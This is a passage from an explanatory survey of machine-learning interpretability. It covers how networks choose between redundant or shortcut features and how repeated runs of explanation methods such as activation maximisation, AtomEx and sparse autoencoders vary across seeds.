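Their own explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where the training loss changes less when the weights change slightly. Measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this, since the first student's minimum was flatter than its teacher's and later students' minima were not consistently flatter still. Their results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, fit less well. The first student was more accurate than its teacher, at 95.94% against 95.23%, but its minimum was slightly less flat on both of their measures. Neither account seems to explain self-distillation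 completely.

### Which of two redundant features a network learns

In the multi-view theory, which features a network learns depends on chance when they are about equally easy to learn. When one feature is clearly easier, the outcome is far more predictable.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets, two of these properties always went together, so either one predicted the label perfectly. After training, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier to decode a property from its internal activations. When two properties went together, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. This order was the same in two network designs and in untrained networks with random weights. Training sometimes made the less decodable property harder to decode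 than it had been before training, even though that property predicted the label perfectly.

A network can also rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one that predicts the label better. In a second experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 bits. A weighted sum of the bits in one half was enough to extract the easy feature, but extracting the hard feature from the other half required combining bits in a way that no weighted sum can. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the networks relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed only 80% of the time.

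*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports the most extreme results. It measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. One threshold is enough for a simple feature, with positive examples on one side and negative ones on the other. In a complex feature, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands along a line, so separating them takes several thresholds.

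Shuffling a feature's values among the test examples breaks its link with the label and leaves the other features unchanged. If a trained network's scores then separate the classes less well, the network was using that feature. Separation is measured on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In one dataset, a single simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling all 249 complex features left separation at 1.0, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to 0.5. The networks did learn the complex features when the simple one was absent.

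Shah and colleagues found the same with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a 0 always above a car and a 1 always above a truck. Four standard network designs all used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone. In another dataset, the simple feature matched the label only 95% of the time, while the complex features always matched it. The networks still used only the simple feature, so their accuracy was about 95% instead of 100%.

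Shah and colleagues also proved that training a network with one hidden layer puts more weight on the simple feature than on the complex one, by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. Their definition of simplicity suits artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. They define the term for networks with one hidden layer and establish the same bias there.

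Ensembles did not help on these datasets because every network had learned the same simple feature, so their average did not use the complex ones either. This limits the multi-view theory to features of comparable difficulty. It also means that agreement between separately trained networks is not evidence that the data contained only one useful feature.

### Availability and activation functions

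Simplicity is only one reason a feature may be easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data from two hidden values and made one more available by multiplying it by a larger number before mixing it into the input. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, since a shortcut that carries real information should get some weight.

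The bias towards the more available feature depended heavily on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output. Networks with linear units, whose output is proportional to their input, showed little bias. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, or tanh units, which level off at both ends, were clearly biased. More layers made the bias stronger.

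For a very wide two-layer ReLU network, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for which feature has more influence. It is the one with the larger product

a × μ

where a is the feature's availability and μ is now half the distance between the two class averages, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. According to the rule, the worse predictor wins if it is more than about 1.24 times as available. The rule gives only the direction of the bias. In the derivation, the two features have exactly equal influence up to the eighth derivative and differ for the first time in the ninth, so the formula is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

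In images, a feature's availability can depend on its area. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network was biased towards the larger shape, even in some cases where the smaller one predicted the label better. The researchers found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Networks classifying the birds relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved their accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting.

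### Encoded features and used features

A network can contain information about a feature that has almost no effect on its class score. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, with a₁ following the background and a₂ following the bird, and the class score is

score = 5a₁ + 0.1a₂

A linear classifier trained on these activations can identify the bird perfectly from a₂. But if a₂ rises by 1, the class score rises by only 0.1. Decoding shows that some weights could extract the feature, but the class score depends on the network's own weights.

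Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined this difference on Waterbirds. They trained networks on versions of the data in which bird and background matched in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, both on ordinary test images and on images with a plain grey background.

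| Training images | Worst accuracy, ordinary images | Worst accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was never trained on images of birds in the wrong setting, and it often classified such images by their background. On grey images with the background removed, it classified birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. These labels came from the network's own class scores, so the result shows that the bird affected the scores, not just that it could be decoded from the network, although a conflicting background could outweigh its effect.

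Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a complete image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This additive combination in a real network is good evidence that one network can use two features for one label. When features combine this way, repeated activation maximisation may return the same blend every time.

It is less clear that training on Waterbirds taught the network both features. All the networks in the table had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted only a new last layer to an ImageNet network, using a small set of images with all combinations equally represented, the worst accuracy was 88.7%. When they trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights and then refitted the last layer in the same way, the worst accuracy was 53.9%. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images,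 so a network has little chance to learn much about birds from it.

Results on CelebA, a much larger collection of portraits, are more encouraging. The task was to recognise blond hair, and gender was the shortcut because only 1% of the training images showed blond men. A network trained from random weights had a worst accuracy of 39.8%, and refitting its last layer raised this to 85.0%. Training had therefore given the network a good representation of hair colour that its original last layer did not use well.

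The cleanest test of what training adds used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks followed the top half and got every image wrong in at least one of the mismatched groups. A linear classifier could still often identify the bottom half from the networks' activations, and for the 7s and 9s it was about 99% accurate in the worst group.

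That figure needs a baseline, because filters learned for one digit may also work for another. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves alone and decoded the bottom halves from those. They still obtained 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. The network trained on complete images did clearly better only for digits, so for clothes and vehicles, decoding gave no sign that training had taught it anything about the bottom half. A few exceptions were enough for the networks to learn the second feature. When top and bottom disagreed in 1% of the training images, decoding from networks trained on complete images beat the baseline in all three cases.

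Removing a feature to test whether a network uses it can mislead. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a network may count a blank top half as evidence for a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Shuffling the feature avoids this problem, since each replacement is a normal value of the feature.

Refitting the last layer can also change which feature dominates, within limits. A standard ImageNet network classified 21.4% of images by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. The original network's features contained some shape information that a new last layer could use, but most of the increase required new features.

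### Several shortcuts at once

Most of these experiments have one intended feature and one shortcut. Real photographs may contain several shortcuts, and suppressing one can make a network rely more on another. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) describes this effect and introduces a dataset called UrbanCars to study it. The task is to identify a car's body type, and the two shortcuts are the background and another object in the picture. The dataset has 4,000 training images for each of its two classes. Every image has separate labels for the car, the background and the object, so researchers can correct for one shortcut and measure how the network's reliance on the other changes.

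The multi-view theory suggests a possible mechanism. While the background predicts the label well, images with the usual background have little influence on the weights. If the training method removes the background, the network no longer fits those images, so they influence the weights again. Training on them then strengthens whichever remaining feature is easiest to learn, which may be the other object rather than the car.

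Li and colleagues proposed using an ensemble of last layers to deal with several shortcuts without this side effect. Later work suggests the problem is still open. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that a network can pass the usual tests, which check whether it avoids known shortcuts, by switching to an unknown one. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a training method for transformers, reports a case in which shortcuts partly offset each other. It suggests this happened because combining a weak shortcut with a strong one made the network rely less on the strong one. How several shortcuts interact in general remained unknown.

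*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) discusses methods that edit training images while keeping the label, for example by replacing the background or removing a watermark. Any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and before this paper there was no theory of when correcting for those shortcuts would strengthen the others. As with the stars and moons, the training data alone cannot show which feature will still predict the label when conditions change.

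## Repeated runs of the same explanation method

The simplest way to look for several reasons behind a class score is to rerun the explanation method and see whether the result changes. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) did this in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, one of the first papers on activation maximisation. In their networks, trained on small images, the search led to the same picture of a unit from most random starts. Those units may each have responded to a single feature, but agreement between runs can't show this, because a score that adds up several features also leads every search to the same blend.

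### Image searches on a fixed network

With larger networks, repeated runs can produce different pictures even from the same starting image. *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, a thesis by Gianluca Carloni, describes six searches for each of eight ImageNet classes. All six used the same initial noise image, settings and seed, but returned similar rather than identical pictures. Carloni regards this variation as useful because it gives several views of what a unit has learned about its class.

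Since the explanation seed stayed the same, the differences probably come from rounding. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary. If the processor kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time, but adding the two 0.4s together first would give 101. Over 2,000 steps, such differences can grow until they are visible.

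Six runs from one start probably explore less than six runs from different starts. With the score max(x₁, x₂), for example, a tiny disturbance changes the answer only if the search begins close to the line between the two basins. The thesis also compares the pictures only by eye, so it is unclear whether they differ in content or only in layout.

A single run can also return several views of an object. When Carloni enlarged the image to 768 by 768 pixels and ran the search for 10,000 steps, the picture for "lemon" showed whole lemons, near and far, and cut ones. Even if six such pictures matched, each would still show several facets.

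Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, did change the random start. TRIBE v2 is a model that predicts brain activity from what a person sees, hears and reads, not a classifier, but the search works the same way. Bladon and Bent looked for still images that raise the predicted activity of one brain region above the average for the rest of the cortex. They ran five searches of 3,000 steps for each of seven regions.

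For the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, the pictures had eyes, noses and mouths in different arrangements. All five runs for a region that responds to motion gave streaks, and all five for a region that responds to scenes gave parallel lines. The search used no trained model of natural images, so the faces did not come from a face generator. Repeating a run with the same seed also changed the picture, though it still looked like a face. Bladon and Bent attribute the change to the processor's low-precision arithmetic.

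This is reasonable evidence that the arrangement varied while the content stayed the same, but it is weaker than five faces from five ordinary runs would be. Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face pictures in their published grid with the clearest face they had ever produced, so only four came from ordinary runs. They also judged the pictures by eye, knowing which region each was for.

Five runs can easily miss a second kind of picture. If 20% of starts lead to it, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five runs miss it. If only 10% of starts lead to it, 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance of finding it. Keeping only the highest-scoring run doesn't help. The best face picture scored 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face, but the highest-scoring run was not clearly the most face-like.

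### How to measure the difference

The most direct measure is pixel distance, such as the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. It is easy to compute but often misleading. If a pattern of smooth stripes is shifted sideways by half a period, so that light and dark change places, it is twice as far from the original as a plain grey image is, even though the stripes are the same. Five faces in different positions would also be far apart by this measure.

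A perceptual embedding avoids much of this problem. Both images go through another trained network, and the distance is the difference between their activations in a late layer, where small shifts matter less. The result then depends on what that network has learned to distinguish. If it is a similar classifier, it may place an image of the bird close to an image of the feeder because it classifies both as "hummingbird".

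Researchers can run a functional test by feeding both images back into the explained network and comparing which internal units they excite. Suppose a class score is the sum of two units' activations. An image that produces activations of 5 and 0 gets the same score as one that produces 0 and 5, but through different units. A difference in units is better evidence of two features than a difference in appearance, but it is not proof, since two units can represent versions of the same property.

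Bladon and Bent report a test of this kind across brain regions. The image made for the second visual area raised the predicted activity of the first visual area to 0.158, slightly more than the image made for the first area did (0.155). Their table covers only the best run for each region, so it doesn't show whether the different faces had the same effect.

Researchers usually compare explanations that mark part of an image by measuring their overlap. The Jaccard index is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If two regions of equal size share half their area, the index is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If they share 92%, it is 0.85.

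An overlap means little without a chance baseline. If two regions each cover a share p of the image and their positions are unrelated, the expected index is roughly

p / (2 − p)

Two randomly placed regions have an expected overlap of 0.05 if each covers a tenth of the image, and 0.33 if each covers half. An overlap of 0.33 between runs is therefore well above chance for the smaller regions but no higher than chance for the larger ones. Photographers also tend to put the object in the middle, which makes regions overlap more than random placement would suggest. A better baseline compares a region from one run with a region that another run marked on a different photograph of the same class.

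### Three runs of AtomEx

Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) used this baseline to test their explanation method, *AtomEx*. It explains one class of a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, called a token. An additional class token gathers information from the patches, and the network uses this token to compute the class scores.

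AtomEx lays a 56-by-56 grid of points over the image and assigns each point to one of twenty groups, according to which of twenty learned prototypes its token most resembles. It discards ten groups, then trains a small surrogate network to reproduce the classifier's decision on whether the image belongs to the class, using only the positions of the other ten. Each group can count either for the class or against it, but not both. AtomEx then turns the supporting groups into a scorecard, on which a group earns points if it covers enough of the image.

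On one scorecard for "beagle", the top of the head is worth 5 points, and four other groups (paws and legs; muzzle and face; ears; neck and back) are worth 2 points each. An image needs 6 points, so the top of the head plus any other group is enough, as are any three of the other four. If the card describes the classifier correctly, many different combinations of parts can lead it to label an image "beagle".

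Another run might have found other groups, so Tredowicz and colleagues trained the surrogate with three seeds for "beagle" and three for "school bus". These are explanation seeds, because they affected only the surrogate's training and the classifier stayed fixed. The surrogates agreed with the classifier on 97.2% to 99.8% of test images, with images inside and outside the class counting equally.

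| Comparison between seeds | Beagle | Chance | School bus | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of all supporting groups together (Jaccard) | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Share of the common supporting area that lies in matched groups | 73% | 29% | 87% | 35% |
| Agreement on how to divide that area (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

The supporting groups cover about a quarter of the image, and the formula gives a chance overlap of 0.14 for groups of that size. The measured baselines are slightly higher, as expected if the objects tend to lie in similar places.

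Tredowicz and colleagues compared individual groups by pairing them one to one across runs so that the pairs shared as many pixels as possible. In every pair of seeds, at most two supporting groups lacked a counterpart. Counterparts overlapped by 0.33 to 0.85, compared with about 0.05 by chance. For the school bus, all three runs found nearly the same parts, such as the roof, the rows of windows and the wheels. For the beagle, one run had a muzzle group that another lacked, and the third had a supporting group that also included specks of grass.

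The two runs explained the same classifier and marked much the same region of the dog, but divided it differently. The missing muzzle group is therefore not evidence that the classifier sometimes does not use muzzles. The number of groups is also a poor estimate of the number of features, even when the overall region is stable.

The stable groups are not necessarily the ones the classifier relies on. Tredowicz and colleagues replaced each supporting group with pixels from another image and measured how far the class score's lead over the other classes fell. As a control, they replaced an area of the same shape elsewhere. Replacing the group reduced the lead more than the control did in 66% of cases for the beagle and 63% for the school bus, so the class with the steadier groups did no better. When a replacement changed the classifier's label, the surrogate followed in only 2–4% of cases,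 so surrogates that agree with one another on ordinary photographs can still fail to predict the effect of removing a part.

### Retraining the network or rerunning the explainer

When the classifier changes between runs, a different explanation may reflect a real difference in what the network learned. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* studies networks that predict success in online courses. The explanation method searches for the smallest change to a student's record that would change the prediction, and gives each entry in the record an importance score. Retraining the networks changed the explanations far more than rerunning the explanation method did.

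For each of four courses, the researchers trained five networks that differed only in their seed and explained the predictions for the same 100 students. They then explained the best network for each course five times, using different explanation seeds. For two of the courses, these reruns barely changed the importance scores.

The five networks for a course on digital signal processing were all about 98% accurate, yet the total time a student spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 in one network and 0.00 in another. The most important entries were all measures of video use, including the number of video clicks and the share of a video that the student replayed. These measures probably rise and fall together, so a network could rely on any of them and make almost the same predictions. The networks may therefore really differ in which measures they use, but the experiment did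 not test this by changing the entries separately.

People may not expect this kind of disagreement. The thesis also reports interviews in which 15 education researchers imagined two equally accurate models with the same design. Three of them could not believe that such models would agree that a student was struggling but give different reasons.

Retraining is not always the larger source of variation, as the SHAP results on large datasets showed. Even when retraining causes all the variation, as in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, different explanations do not necessarily come from different features.

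In one experiment, sentences of one class always contained the name "John", and sentences of the other class had a random word in its place, so only the presence of "John" determined the label. The researchers compared 100 equally accurate networks by correlating each network's word scores with the average scores of the others. For sentences without "John", the correlation was about 0.7. The explainer can score only words that are present, so it could not mark the absence of "John" and spread the scores over irrelevant words instead. When the second class always contained "James", which gave each class its own telltale word, the correlation was almost perfect.

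Averaging removes much of the noise from the scores, so a correlation of 0.7 with the average of many networks implies a lower correlation between individual networks. If every pair of networks has the same correlation r, each network's correlation with the average is about √r, so 0.7 corresponds to only about 0.49 between two networks. Some of that agreement also has little to do with the label, since words at the beginning and end of a sentence tended to get higher scores.

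### Identical class scores with opposite maps

Two networks can give every image exactly the same class scores and still produce opposite explanations. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) prove this in *The Explainability Illusion* for a popular method of explaining vision transformers. The method applies the final scoring step to each patch token as if it were the class token. This produces a map of scores for a class such as "cat", and people usually expect the patches that show the cat to score highest.

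A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the evidence for "cat" is 6 in one patch and 1 in each of two others. The network stores each patch's evidence divided by a number α. It then adds up the stored values, multiplies the sum by α, and adds the result to every token. The class token starts at zero, so α cancels and it always ends at 8. Each patch token ends at 8 plus its own stored value:

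| α | Class token | Cat patch | Each other patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| −1 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 8.006 | 8.001 |

The map highlights the cat when α = 1, highlights everything else when α = −1, and is almost flat when α is very large. The class scores are identical in every version, so training can't use them to favour one over another. The theorem covers a one-layer transformer that classifies its data optimally. On average, the map favours the object for any positive α and the background for any α of −1 or below.

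The same contrast appears in full-sized networks, although their class scores are not identical. In ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, the object's patches had a higher average score than the background in 98.4% of images. In DeiT-S/16, another accurate classifier, this was true of only 1.4%. When Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images, changing only the training seed could change the type of map.

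So if retraining reverses a map of this kind, the new network does not necessarily use the background. Methods that use only the input and the class score do not have this problem. Activation maximisation, for example, would return the same image for every α from the same starting point, because changing α would not change the score or its gradient at any input.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

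A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions in the original network's activation space and rebuilds each activation pattern from a few of them. Researchers often call these directions features and hope that each one represents something a person can name. If the list were a true inventory of what the network uses, training the autoencoder again on the same network should produce the same list.

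Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. They kept the language model, the data and the order of the data fixed, and changed only the autoencoder's initial weights. Each run lists its directions in an arbitrary order, so they paired the directions from two runs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

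Each direction has one set of weights for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activations. Paulo and Belrose counted a direction as shared if both sets matched it to the same direction in the other run with a cosine of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 45 degrees. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 directions. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 directions, they shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the directions in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

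Many, but not all, of the unshared directions were hard to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other run responded to something else. A single run can therefore miss patterns that people would recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features found in a run are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

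Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, followed this up with 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. For each of the 16,384 directions in a run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar one, again defined as a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of the directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

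The unstable directions also mattered less. Removing stable directions made the rebuilt activations much worse, while removing four times as many unstable ones changed them only slightly. The unstable directions were active less than half as often, but removing four times as many more than made up for this, so their rarity doesn't explain the smaller effect. Many of the unstable directions responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

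The unstable directions may be different descriptions of the same thing. Any two directions at right angles in a plane can describe every point in it, so two runs can find different pairs without losing information. The shifted stripe patterns with a single underlying feature are another example. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a direction they learned for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

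It is harder to show that this explains the unstable directions in GPT-2. They occupy a smaller region than the stable ones, but its effective dimension is still about 450 to 500 out of 768. Two flat regions with 450 dimensions each must share at least 132 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Another test provides better evidence. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the unstable directions of one run, and it worked almost as well on other runs, so the unstable directions tend to lie in similar places. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable direction arises in this way.

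Longer training did not remove the disagreement. The share of unstable directions levelled off at about 8%, even after the autoencoder had trained on activations from 10 billion pieces of text. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable directions (0.6% or less). But it rebuilt the activations less accurately at a similar level of sparsity, so an explainer can become more repeatable by describing the network less well.

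As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable directions fell sharply, but the directions could still score highly on an automatic test of how well short descriptions fit them. Directions that sound meaningful can therefore come from a network that has learned nothing, and in this case only the repeated runs revealed the problem.

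## Synthetic images steered towards different facets of a class

Rerunning a search produces a second kind of picture only by chance, so researchers have looked for ways to steer the search. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) steered it by switching off parts of the network. Any photograph leaves many internal units at zero, and which units these are depends on the kind of photograph. They grouped the photographs of a class by their activations in the last hidden layer, then ran activation maximisation with only the units typical of one group switched on. The resulting pictures of a class differed in scale, viewing angle, colour or content.

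Wei and colleagues also switched off a random half of the units in two layers. Different selections gave different styles of object, and changing the selection made more difference than changing the random start. But people want to explain the complete network, in which the units that were switched off might outweigh the features these images show.

### One starting image for each group of photographs

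In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues left the network intact and changed where the search begins. With a random start, nothing determines which facet to draw, so one corner of the picture may turn into a red pepper and another into a green one. A start that already resembles one facet should make this less likely. For each class, the procedure has six steps:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each image.
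2. Reduce each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.
3. Place the images on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
4. Divide the map into ten groups with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of ten centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
5. Average the 15 images closest to each centre, pixel by pixel, into one blurry picture.
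6. Run activation maximisation for the class score from each blurry picture.

For "grocery store", the synthetic images showed rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For "movie theater", they showed rows of seats in front of a stage and the outside of the building by day and by night. The "bell pepper" images included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green ones on the plant or on a cutting board.

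For two of the grocery store pictures, the network ranked "grocery store" only second, behind "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other. Nguyen and colleagues point out that many training photographs of grocery stores show only rows of apples or artichokes. The search raises the grocery store score without holding down the others, so fruit can raise two scores at once. A facet can therefore raise a class's score without making that class the top label.

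Nguyen and colleagues chose the number ten by hand, and k-means returns as many groups as the user asks for, so ten pictures are not evidence of ten features. They call finding the true number of facets an open question. Several groups may also share one feature. For example, red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in piles, might all raise the score through their glossy skin.

Some of the variety may also come from the images the searches started with. Wei and colleagues made six versions of a photograph in pop-art colours, and the activations in a late layer differed from the original's by less than 1%. If the bell pepper score is similarly insensitive to overall colour, a search that starts from a green blur can end at a green pepper even though the green has no effect on the score.

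### When the start does not determine the result

Nguyen and colleagues also started searches between two facets. They blended two photographs from different groups in different proportions and ran a search from each blend. In the ostrich series, one photograph showed heads against a blue sky and the other showed birds on a grassy plain. The searches produced one kind of picture or the other, not a mixture.

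The ostrich score may be disjunctive, since an additive score could be expected to produce a mixture, but the lack of a mixture could also have other causes. Sky and grass cannot fill the same pixels. The search also smooths the image at every step, which removes faint outlines first and so favours whichever photograph has stronger outlines.

The blends also provide evidence about why averaged starting images work. The average may supply a general layout of colours, or it may contain faint copies of all 15 photographs, with the search recovering one or several of them. The ostrich result fits the second explanation, but the searches did not recover the photographs faithfully. The number of ostriches changed even when the search started from a single unblended photograph, and a cheeseburger and a milk can came out smaller than in their averaged starting images. Nguyen and colleagues consider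 the evidence inconclusive.

A series for the class "fishing reel" went from a fisherman against water and sky to a fish lying on grass. At the fisherman's end, the first two searches unexpectedly produced a close-up of a reel, and the fisherman appeared only from the third blend onwards. At the other end, the search added more fish instead of reels. These extra fish are probably the most informative result, because the search used no trained model of photographs that could have supplied them. They suggest that fish raise the fishing reel score, which would make fish a shortcut feature like the hummingbird feeder.

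Searches that started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper ended at a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues offer three explanations:

- Stuffed and whole peppers have so much in common, such as shiny skin, that the start is too weak to hold the search at the stuffed kind.
- The network has never learned to associate stuffing with bell peppers.
- Whole peppers are much more common in the training images, so their basin of attraction is larger and the gradients towards them are steeper.

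Replacing the stuffing in real photographs of stuffed peppers with something neutral could help to separate these explanations. If the network ignores stuffing, the score should stay about the same. If stuffing does raise the score and the search merely failed to reach such images, the score should fall.

Searches that start from very different images can also end at the same picture. For one hidden unit, searches from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended at a yellow dog. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether such units combine unrelated content. Photographs of photocopiers and trucks were among those that activated this unit most, yet the searches produced neither. A unit may therefore respond to a facet that is missing from the synthetic images. In preliminary trials, a penalty for moving too far from the starting image's internal activations did not help.

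### Rewarding pictures for being different

Starting images from a dataset can reveal only the kinds of picture that the dataset contains. *Feature Visualization* describes a method without this limit, which optimises several images together and rewards them for being unlike one another. For each image, it computes a table of numbers called a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of filters i and j in a layer:

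Gᵢⱼ = sum over all positions of (response of filter i × response of filter j)

An entry is large when both filters respond strongly in the same places, wherever those places are. Moving an object sideways therefore changes the matrix very little. The diversity term compares every image a with every other image b:

C = − sum over all a ≠ b of (Gₐ · G_b) / (|Gₐ| |G_b|)

Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two Gram matrices written out as long lists. The search then maximises C together with the activations.

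In one example, the ordinary search for an image that excites a hidden unit produced a picture with eyes and downward-curving edges, so the unit seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, suggesting that the unit responded to fur instead. Photographs that excite the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

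Olah and his co-authors warn that the diversity term can also add unrelated content, such as eyes. Suppose one filter responds to fur and another to eyes. Two pictures of fur alone have a cosine similarity of 1. Adding eyes to one of them, away from the fur, lowers the similarity to 0.71 if the eyes activate their filter as strongly as the fur activates its own. The diversity term improves even if the unit under study doesn't respond to eyes.

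This makes missing content more informative than added content. If a picture without eyes still excites the unit strongly, the unit does not need eyes to respond strongly, whereas a picture may contain eyes only because the other pictures do not. The differences between the pictures can also be unnatural in other ways. For a unit that responds to balls, the term produced several types of ball but did not separate them cleanly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls.

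Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, reward the distance between the two most similar images instead of the sum of distances over all pairs. A sum can be high even when some of the images are identical. For example, four points spaced evenly around a circle have the same total cosine similarity as two pairs of identical points on opposite sides, even though the second arrangement occupies only two positions on the circle.

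Cadena and colleagues first tried their method on an artificial unit that responds to stripes in any horizontal position, though slightly more strongly in some than in others. Four of six ordinary searches ended at the same picture, although every position gave more than 80% of the maximum activation. With the reward for distance between pictures, the six pictures spread evenly over the positions.

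They then applied it to one layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, and increased the reward as far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum. The distance between the two most similar pictures at least doubled for every unit, and for some it grew a hundredfold. The pictures varied much less for units in a network with random weights, so most of the variety came from training.

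Random restarts had therefore missed a lot of variety but, as with the stripes, that variety doesn't necessarily come from several features. One VGG-19 unit responded to a dark grid in any position and at any angle, so its pictures look different but show the same feature.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) gives a more extreme case from a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. It describes searches for images that activate directions a sparse autoencoder found inside the model. For one direction, searches from different seeds consistently gave delicate strokes running from top left to bottom right. The photographs that activated this direction shared that diagonal composition but no object or texture. Someone who grouped them by subject would probably see several facets where there is one feature. The optimised pictures also reached activations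 of 7 to 8 or more, about twice the maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation, so they show how the model responds to stronger inputs than it usually gets.

### Variety from an image generator

Another way to get realistic pictures is to let the search choose only among images that a trained generator can draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a code y, a list of numbers, into an image. The search leaves both the generator and the classifier unchanged and adjusts the code to maximise

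S(G(y)) − λ|y|

where S is the class score and λ is 0.005. The results look far more like photographs than earlier ones, which raises the question of what the generator contributed.

Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered copy of every class. The copied images had their quarters shuffled for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The same generator produced pictures for the altered classes that showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details, respectively.

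In another experiment, they took five classes whose synthetic images did not show a whole, typical object. They moved the typical photographs (between 2% and 18% of each class) into new classes and trained a new classifier. The synthetic images for the new classes then showed an entire school bus and a terrier standing on its feet. The generator could already produce such images, so the earlier ones probably reflected the mixture of photographs in each class.

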